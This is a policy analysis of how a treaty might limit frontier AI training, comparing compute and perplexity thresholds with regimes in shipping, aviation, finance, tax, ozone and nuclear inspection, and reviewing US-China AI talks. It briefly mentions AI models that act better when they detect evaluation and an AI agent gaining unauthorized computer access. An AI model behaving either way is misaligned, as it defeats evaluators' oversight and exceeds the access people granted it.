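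PauseAI also admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of its threshold may be hard to enforce. Testers can't think of every way a model might cause harm, so they may not test for the ability that matters. The tests may also become less reliable, because a model that can tell it is being evaluated could behave better during the test than afterwards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, according to The Free Press Journal.

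Some researchers suggest basing the threshold on a model's parameter count. Heim and Koessler prefer training compute because the two usually rise together and compute is easier to monitor. Developers could also easily evade a parameter limit by training a smaller model on more data.

A trigger could instead depend on the developer's size, as the $500 million revenue test in the state laws does. This spares small companies and could cover everything a large one does, including algorithm research and inference. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors may have almost no revenue, and a government laboratory has none. A threshold based on training costs would cover both, but it would go out of date even faster than a compute threshold if chips also became cheaper. Companies could hide costs by renting computers from an affiliate at a low price.

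Combining triggers can reduce some of these errors, but a treaty must specify whether meeting one trigger is enough. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 8 of the dangerous models and 12 harmless ones, while a capability test catches 8 dangerous and 9 harmless. If their errors are unrelated, a rule requiring either trigger would catch nearly all 10 dangerous models and about 20 harmless ones. A rule requiring both would catch about 6 dangerous models and only 1 harmless one. Requiring just one trigger therefore suits licensing better than a ban, which would forbid about 20 harmless models.

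### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also wanted common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), one possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

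To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text it hasn't trained on and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next:

log-perplexity = −(average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities)

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code. The next table converts the scores into typical probabilities, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

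| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities expected, but unknown |

A perplexity limit would solve part of the efficiency problem. If a better algorithm let a developer reach a score of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the limit would still apply. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, considers perplexity a much better basis than compute alone for this reason. But the limit would not make small developers easier to find.

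A perplexity limit would also fail to account for reasoning. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. If the industry had adopted a limit slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023, most of OpenAI's progress over the next three years might have stayed within it. This is probably the best reason to use perplexity only alongside other measurements, as Pachocki proposes.

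Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Measuring the error per character instead of per token would address the difference in tokens. Companies could also use the same test, as Microsoft did when it measured one of its models on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But a developer could stay under a limit measured on code by training its model on less code, so a treaty would need varied test data that an independent body kept secret.

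Choosing the limit would be difficult even with perfect measurements. OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and it doesn't know the lowest score a model could reach. Pachocki expects small improvements near that lowest score to bring larger gains in intelligence. He has not suggested a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not his proposed limit. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative.

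A treaty would still need to count compute, because inspectors can measure perplexity only with access to the model, and a company could hand over a weaker model. Compute records could show which training runs were large enough to have produced a more capable model than the company declared.

OpenAI has promised to support compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Pachocki's limits would require governments to agree on who decides whether a monitoring milestone has been reached. If each company decided for itself, the one with the lowest standard would pass the limit first, and the others would be under pressure to follow.

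## What international standards did to undercutting in other industries

In shipping, finance and several other industries, a government can win business or save money by regulating less strictly than other countries. Governments have tried to stop this undercutting with international rules, but the results vary widely. These rules worked best where violations were easy to see and violators lost access to large markets, and worst where outsiders could not tell how a country applied the rules or where a powerful country wanted an exemption.

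Advanced AI has some of the features that helped in other industries, mainly that very few companies can make its chips. But it lacks a cheap and safe substitute. Having substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made the ozone treaty much easier to keep.

### Ship owners who choose their own regulator

A merchant ship is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose among dozens of countries. Some run open registries, which accept foreign owners' ships for a fee. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity on their registers at the start of 2026, although the largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. An owner who dislikes one country's safety rules can register the ship in another country without moving any employees.

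The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, sets common standards for ship safety and pollution. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is supposed to enforce them, but a country that wants to register more ships has a reason to be lenient. Countries therefore also inspect foreign ships that visit their ports. In Europe and Canada, 27 maritime authorities coordinate these inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. They can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and ban the worst offenders from their ports.

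In 2025 the Paris MoU's member authorities carried out 16,474 inspections, detained 688 ships and banned 19, according to the MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The table uses the report's figures for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Inspections that ended in detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
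| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% |

The three giant open registries do worse than Norway but far better than Comoros or Cameroon. The laxest registries have not become the largest, as they should have if open competition for ships always drove standards to the bottom. A bad record deters shipowners because inspectors consider a ship's flag when deciding which ships to check. The figures don't prove that lax flags make ships unsafe, since owners of old ships may seek out those flags.

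Detained ships lost an average of 5.6 days in 2025, according to RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg*. At that average, the expected delay from a typical inspection is less than two hours for a Norwegian ship and almost two days for a Cameroonian one. This penalty is modest, but owners also save only a modest amount by neglecting a ship.

Ships improved after the Paris MoU began choosing them for inspection by risk. SWZ Maritime reports that inspectors found roughly 80,000 deficiencies in 2008 and 41,000 in 2017. Inspections also fell, from about 24,000 to 18,000, but the average number of deficiencies per inspection still dropped from 3.3 to 2.3. Inspectors were by then concentrating on riskier ships, which should have raised the average. However, there was no comparison group, and owners scrapped many old ships during the shipping slump that began in 2008. Some of the progress has also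 been lost. The share of inspections that ended in detention fell to 3% in 2019 but was back at 4.2% in 2025.

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, followed individual ships through 874 repeat inspections. Inspectors found 63% fewer deficiencies than at the previous inspection. Part of this drop would probably have happened anyway, because a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection tends to look better at the next, but so large a drop suggests that owners do make repairs.

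Other owners change their ships' flags instead. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* used six years of data on 7,500 ships and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to switch registries. Switching doesn't help much if the next port also inspects. In the Asia-Pacific, countries in a similar agreement detained 1,255 ships in 2025, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

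Rules that depend on a ship's flag are much easier to escape. The EU bars ships flying its members' flags from using scrapyards it hasn't approved, but an owner can switch to another flag before the ship's last voyage. A global treaty on ship recycling dates from 2009 but took effect only in June 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

A growing number of ships avoid the system altogether. PortNews' *IMO lists 587 ships under false flags* (2026) reports that the IMO's database listed 587 ships flying false flags in November 2026, including flags of countries that don't run an international registry. The number was 470 at the end of 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). That article cites a calculation by the data company Windward that about 90% of the tankers using fraudulent registries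 are under Western sanctions. The owners of these tankers are mostly trying to sell oil that sanctions prohibit, rather than save money on safety equipment.

"Shadow" oil tankers can operate outside international shipping standards because enough buyers will take their oil. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) cites a broker's estimate that there were 1,140 of them in August 2025, more than 18% of the world's tanker fleet. Some pass along European coasts without calling at a port, so port inspectors never board them. An AI treaty that excluded a large group of countries might likewise encourage them to develop their own chip supply and find their own customers.

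### Airlines from states with weak oversight

An airline can't change countries as easily as a ship can. Agreements on international routes usually reserve each country's routes for airlines that its citizens own and control, so a German airline that moved to a laxer country would risk losing its routes from Germany. Governments neglect aviation safety more because inspectors cost money than because they want to attract foreign airlines. Aviation is therefore better evidence about improving weak regulators than about stopping a race to the bottom.

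The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets the standards and audits each country's oversight, scoring how much of the required system is in place. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, ICAO had audited 93% of its members by the end of 2010, and the global average score was 61% in an ICAO safety report that covered 2012. In the audits from 2022 to 2024, the average was 68.67%, though only 56.05% for accident investigation, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*.

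That is slow progress, and the two averages may not cover the same countries. ICAO has found that countries with better scores tend to have fewer accidents, but richer countries also have newer aircraft and better airports, so the correlation doesn't show how many accidents the audits prevented.

ICAO can't ground an airline, but the United States enforces ICAO's standards by limiting access to its own market. The *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a foreign government can oversee its airlines to those standards. If a government fails, its airlines can keep their existing American flights but can't add new ones. American airlines must also stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own names, and the FAA watches the foreign airlines more closely, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.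 Costa Rica received a failing rating in 2019, which barred its airlines from starting new American routes, the foundation reported in *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019).

The airlines lose business because of their government's failure, so they have reason to demand better inspectors. American passengers lose little, since other airlines can fly them, and this makes the penalty much easier for the United States to impose. An American official told the Flight Safety Foundation that the programme had raised standards in more than 100 countries. However, he was praising his own government's programme, and his figure doesn't separate the programme's effect from the effects of ICAO's audits or economic growth.

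### Lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls

A country can attract deposits by asking few questions about where the money came from. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates countries' controls on money laundering and publishes two lists. The blacklist names countries that aren't cooperating, and the FATF calls for countermeasures against them. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses. It carries no formal restrictions, but banks may avoid these countries because dealing with them takes more checks and brings more legal risk.

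Researchers disagree about how much gray-listing costs a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a drop of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, the first estimate comes to $1.9 billion and the second to $325 million to $650 million.

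Part of the gap comes from what they measured. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, so they left out any money that investors withdrew during the evaluation. They also review older studies that found little or no effect, many of which used yearly data that could hide a sudden drop. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is probably the better guide to the effect of the listing itself, and the effect they found is still a heavy penalty for a poor country.

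After a country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40% to 70% of the loss. This gives countries more reason to avoid being listed, but less reason to fix their laws once they are. An AI treaty that used a similar list would need a quick way to restore trade with countries that returned to compliance.

Lagarda and Verastegui stress that capital flows measure the penalty, not the amount of money laundering, and cite the argument that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested actual compliance by posing as customers and emailing thousands of firms that set up companies. International standards require these firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of those that replied didn't ask for proper identification.

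Firms in tax havens obeyed the rule more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries. This is evidence against the idea that small havens were the main source of undercutting. It fits a system in which rich countries pressure small ones but face little pressure themselves. In 2021 the United States passed a law requiring many companies to report their real owners to the government, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

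### Capital rules for banks

Bank capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to pay. Holding more of it makes a bank safer but usually less profitable. In the 1980s, American and British regulators wanted stricter capital rules but feared that their banks would lose business to Japanese banks with less capital. The Basel Accord of 1988 therefore set a common minimum of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. At large banks in the main participating countries, the average ratio rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a review by the Basel Committee, which writes the standards. Banks were also under pressure from markets and national regulators to hold more capital, so the accord may not have caused the whole increase.

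Later versions of the Basel accord let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked a group of banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their assessments differed so much that some banks with a true capital ratio of 10% could have reported anything from 8% to 12%. A bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If its model reduces the weighted assets to $83 billion, it reports 12% without having become any safer. AI developers that measure the dangers of their own models could understate them in the same way.

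When a strict rule covers only some competitors, the others can weaken its effect, as happened in British banking. From 1998 to 2007, the UK regulator set different capital requirements for different banks, but branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), the economists Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found that banks lent less when the regulator raised their requirements. The foreign branches lent more, which offset about a third of the reduction, so the higher requirements still achieved most of their aim.

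The latest accord, Basel III, partly closes this gap. When a country adds a temporary capital requirement during a lending boom, other members must apply it to their own banks' loans in that country, up to a limit. An AI treaty could similarly require every party to enforce a stricter country's safety rules on companies that sell models there.

The Basel Committee publishes reviews of how members apply its standards but can't punish them. In 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", its second-worst grade, and no penalty followed. Members have also kept competing on regulation despite agreeing to the same standard. In January 2025, Britain postponed its final Basel III rules by a year, to 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do and the competitiveness of British banks. The EU has twice postponed its rules for trading risk for similar reasons.

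### The global minimum tax

For decades, governments have competed for companies by cutting taxes. The average corporate tax rate in countries tracked by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2023. In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

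The agreement allows countries to keep low tax rates, but lets other countries collect the difference up to 15%. If a French company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country collects €5 million and France can collect the missing €10 million. If France doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The real calculation leaves out a return on local staff and equipment. Because the low rate no longer saves the company money, the country has a reason to charge 15% and collect the extra tax itself. Ireland raised its tax on large multinationals to 15% in 2024, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% in 2025.

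Other countries took away the benefit of undercutting, so no inspector had to catch these governments cheating and nobody had to punish them. A treaty on AI licences might do something similar. If a model was trained without a safety review, the treaty could let any country where the company sells it carry out the review and charge the company for it. The company would then save nothing by training in a country without licences, although the review would come too late to make the training safer.

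It is too early to measure how far the tax has reduced competition. Companies can still receive certain tax credits without triggering the top-up, so governments have a reason to offer more of them. Revesz's warning that competition moves to whatever a common rule leaves out applies here too. In its 2024 report on tax evasion, the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated that loopholes had cut the expected revenue by about half.

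The agreement also changed when the United States objected. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from top-up taxes by foreign governments, and Congress dropped its plan. The wider group of governments accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies still pay the minimum taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their own borders. The United States also has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets a company average its rates across countries, so profits in a tax haven can still be taxed at less than 15%.

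Market access had been the agreement's main strength, and the United States used its own market to win an exemption. Other governments would find it at least as hard to hold the United States or China to a strict AI rule.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

In the 1980s, scientists linked damage to the ozone layer to CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. If only some countries had banned CFCs, factories could have moved elsewhere and sold the gases back to them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 prevented this by requiring its members to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members later extended the ban to some products that contained the gases. They exempted non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits.

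As more countries joined the treaty, the market open to non-parties shrank, so staying out became more expensive. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-damaging substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state around 2040.

The trade rules were not the only reason for this. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly from fewer cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. By that estimate, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The large chemical companies that made CFCs could also expect to sell the substitutes that were on their way. Developing countries got more time to switch and money to help them do so.

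Even this treaty had a serious violation. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A second team, led by Matthew Rigby, traced at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China. China tightened enforcement after the findings became public, and emissions had fallen again by 2019.

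Scientists detected this violation through air measurements that no government could falsify, but it still took them about six years. That wait only briefly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, which takes decades. An illegal training run leaves nothing in the air to measure and could be over in weeks.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot establish

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries aren't secretly taking nuclear material from civilian plants. They weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with each country's records. If 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing in a form that a country could use in a weapon with little further work, they aim to notice within about a month.

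Inspectors can also show that a declaration is false. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times, but inspectors couldn't tell how much plutonium North Korea had hidden, and the government refused them access to two suspicious sites. The agency's failure in Iraq showed that good accounts of known material don't prove that there is no other material.

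Inspectors also cannot know what a government will later do with material it holds legally. That problem is worse for AI. A country with low-enriched uranium must enrich it further before it can make a bomb. A data centre with ten thousand H100s that runs permitted jobs could switch to a forbidden one within hours and exceed a 10^24 FLOP cap in less than three days. Monthly inspections would be far too slow, so inspectors would have to monitor such a site continuously.

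### How advanced AI compares

Seven regimes are too few to show which feature mattered most, especially since the ozone treaty had nearly all the features. The table shows which regimes had each feature and to what extent advanced AI shares it.

| Feature | Where it helped | Where it was weak or missing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible violations | Shipping, where inspectors can board | Bank risk models, money laundering | Large data centres are visible; small sites and careless licences are not |
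| Loss of market access | Ozone, aviation, shipping | Basel, which has no penalty | Strong against companies that export; weak against military projects |
| Few producers | Ozone | Shipping, money laundering | Very few chip makers; many people can copy a model |
| Cheap substitute | Ozone | Tax, banking | None for the most capable models |

Nobody can see that an AI model is dangerous the way a port inspector can see a broken fire door. A licensing treaty would therefore have some of Basel's problems, with each country and company judging risk by its own methods. Checking a compute cap would be more like port inspection, because a training run is either above the threshold or below it. This is a reason to prefer simple rules where rivals don't trust one another's judgement, even if those rules fit the danger less exactly.

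In shipping, a two-day delay was enough to make a lax flag unattractive because lax rules saved the owner so little. A country that expects AI to bring military dominance would accept far larger commercial losses. In the two-state game, raising a lone undercutter's payoff from 8 to 20 raised the necessary penalty sevenfold. Restricting market access could therefore stop a small country from using weak rules to attract AI companies, but it probably couldn't stop a great power from racing.

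An AI treaty's best advantage over these earlier agreements is the concentrated supply of chips. Even CFCs came from more factories than the most advanced AI chips do, and a government that loses access to those chips can't quickly make its own. Treaty members could therefore punish a country for cheating by cutting off its chips, which would also make further cheating harder. Grey-listing a country for weak money-laundering controls reduces investment there but doesn't prevent the laundering. The chip advantage could fade. China is building up its own chip industry, and if less advanced chips became good enough for dangerous models, cutting off a country's supply would hurt it much less.

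Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs and keep selling refrigerators, but an AI company that obeys a compute cap has to give up the more capable model and the revenue it would have earned from customers or armies. Smaller, specialized systems could replace that model for some uses, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wants the most capable general model. The closest substitute would be a reliable way to make powerful models safe at little extra cost. In the earlier example of a country deciding whether to require licences, nobody left when complying cost almost nothing. Research that makes safety cheaper could therefore do as much to stop undercutting as stronger penalties, and governments could fund it before agreeing on a treaty.

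## Which governments would have to join, and what would keep them in

A treaty on large training runs could start with few members, because only a handful of countries have frontier developers, make the most advanced chips or host the largest data centres. But the United States and China would both have to join. By late November 2026 they had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but had not agreed on any safety standard or compute limit.

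Governments can put pressure on one another by controlling access to chips, rented computing power and customers. Using any of these has drawbacks, and the United States is already using its control of chips for a different purpose, to stay ahead of China.

### The few governments that matter most

| What a country has | Main examples | What could happen if it stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States, China | They could train the most capable models without a licence |
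| Makers of chips, or of the machines and materials for them | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, United States | New chips could go to unregistered data centres |
| Very large data centres | United States, China, Gulf states | Foreign companies could train their models there |

The United States appears in all three rows, so a treaty without it would leave out most of what needs regulating. China has its own frontier developers and a growing chip industry. If China stayed out, the treaty would restrain the United States but not its main rival.

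Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would have trouble signing a treaty, because China claims it as part of its territory and most governments don't recognize it as a state. But Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. A chip registry could use a similar arrangement if China accepted it.

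The number of countries that host large data centres could fall. On 20 November, President Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). If he enforced this, a treaty would need fewer members to cover most of the world's compute, but the United States would have even more power to block it.

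The American president also needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present to bind the country to a formal treaty. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can leave it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way under Obama, left under Trump, returned under Biden and left again under Trump. A rival that expected the same of an AI agreement would be reluctant to give up anything it couldn't quickly get back.

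### Why the leader may refuse limits that the follower wants

Suppose two countries race to build the most advanced AI. The winner gets 10 points and the loser gets nothing, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 10 points. If there is no catastrophe, the country that is ahead has an 80% chance of winning. A treaty would remove the risk of catastrophe but slow progress, leaving 8 points for the two countries to share.

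| Outcome | Leader gets | Follower gets | Who prefers it to a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.4 on average | −0.4 on average | – |
| Treaty with equal shares | 4 | 4 | The follower |
| Treaty that favours the leader | 5 | 3 | Both |

The leader rejects equal shares of the benefits because it expects to do slightly better by racing. It would accept equal shares if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 22%. It would also accept a treaty that gave it a larger share.

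Agreement becomes impossible if both countries are too confident of winning. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, each expects 4.4 points from a race. Together they would need 8.8 points from the treaty, which offers only 8. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, describes something close to this. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

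Trump has reasoned much like the leader in this example. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, he said the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said the country would not be "putting on brakes". In these remarks, he left out the danger a race could pose to the winner, which is the main reason a leader might accept limits.

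A country that is behind in AI won't welcome every limit. If it and the leading country had to stay below the same compute threshold, it could catch up with the leader's existing models. If both instead had to halve their stock of chips, a leader with 10 million would keep 5 million and a follower with 2 million would keep 1 million, so the follower would still have a fifth as many chips as the leader.

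Japan accepted a limit of this second kind in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. China has a similar objection to nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. Global Times calls such talks neither fair nor realistic at this stage because China's arsenal is so much smaller. Beijing would probably object as strongly to an AI treaty that preserved the American lead.

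### What a country outside the treaty could offer

A country that stayed out could invite companies to train there without a licence, and it wouldn't need much hardware to do so. At the speed assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

The fewer countries that offer unlicensed training, the more each could earn. Suppose ten companies would each pay $1 billion to avoid licensing delays. If ten countries offered unlicensed training, they would earn an average of $1 billion each. If nine of them joined the treaty, the last could collect all $10 billion. A treaty with wide membership but no penalties for outsiders would therefore reward the last countries to hold out.

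Members can reverse this by refusing to buy unlicensed models, as under the certification plan. They could also apply the rule to their own companies abroad, so that an American developer would need a licence wherever it trained its models. The United States already applies its law against bribing foreign officials to American companies' conduct abroad. A developer could escape the rule only by becoming a foreign company, and its investors and staff might refuse to follow.

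Neither measure would stop a non-party government from training models for its own army or spies. Other governments could limit such projects only by withholding chips, equipment and rented computing power, which works only against countries that can't make enough chips themselves.

### What the American and Chinese governments say they want

Trump has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

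His other remarks that week were more favourable to rules. He said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times. These statements are compatible if he means rules that each country writes for itself, with some cooperation against accidents. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, similarly thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

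At home, Trump has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Its audits could eventually give other governments some evidence about American models. But a company could leave without breaking any law, and the accord contains no promise that China could hold the American government to.

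China's official position sounds more favourable to a treaty. In September, a reporter asked whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organization for global cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai.

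China could support global AI governance without supporting a compute limit. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, objections clearly aimed at American chip controls. A treaty that suited China would therefore probably give it better access to chips, which the United States is trying to deny it.

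In its agreements with Washington, China has not offered to slow down on AI. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Trump is a poor authority on what China wants, but nothing in the text Beijing published afterwards contradicts him.

### What the two governments have agreed

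In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, but the American one says "SI" wherever the Chinese one says "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use "SI", Trump's term.

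Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report or how much each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he would include an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

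Triolo adds that before the channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. Under the American state laws, companies have days to send such reports, which go to state authorities. A national government that relied on these reports might learn of a fast-moving attack too late to warn anyone.

China's commerce ministry says its AI dialogue with the United States is part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and held its first session in September. Including AI in the trade consultations makes it easier to bargain over safety and chips together, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until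 10 January 2027.

In a speech on American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he warned against "illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods could help later negotiators write a common standard, though neither country would have to use the other's methods or block a model that failed.

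After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that a human must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise concerns how armies use AI, so each country could keep it while training models of any size.

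The two governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The experts who spoke to VOA had modest hopes for them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. McGuire suspected that the September results were already close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

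None of these agreements sets a safety standard, requires a licence or limits compute. They might prevent an accident from turning into a military crisis, but they don't change what either government gains by regulating its own companies lightly.

### Withholding chips and computing power

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines can refuse to sell them to a government that stays out of a treaty or breaks it. The United States already restricts sales to China. According to Bessent, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get is the H200, a newer relative of the H100, and they need a licence for it.

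US restrictions on chip exports to China exist to preserve an American lead, so China can't end them by adopting safety rules. That makes them a poor way to enforce a treaty, because a threat works only if complying would avoid the punishment. China has also already lost access to the best chips, so it has less to fear from a threat to withhold them. To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to offer China better ones for joining. Mint reports that Bessent expects no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports.

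Refusing to sell is also expensive. At about $31,000 per H100, withholding 100,000 chips costs the industry $3.1 billion in sales. Those chips would let the buyer complete one run of 10^26 FLOP every month, so a government worried about such a run might think the price reasonable. But the companies that lose the sales will disagree, and some of them are in Taiwan or the Netherlands, whose governments would have to justify the loss.

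A country targeted by chip controls can retaliate. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. China can also make its own chips, as Trump has acknowledged. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If he is right, chip controls could support a treaty for some years, but using them now speeds up China's effort to supply itself.

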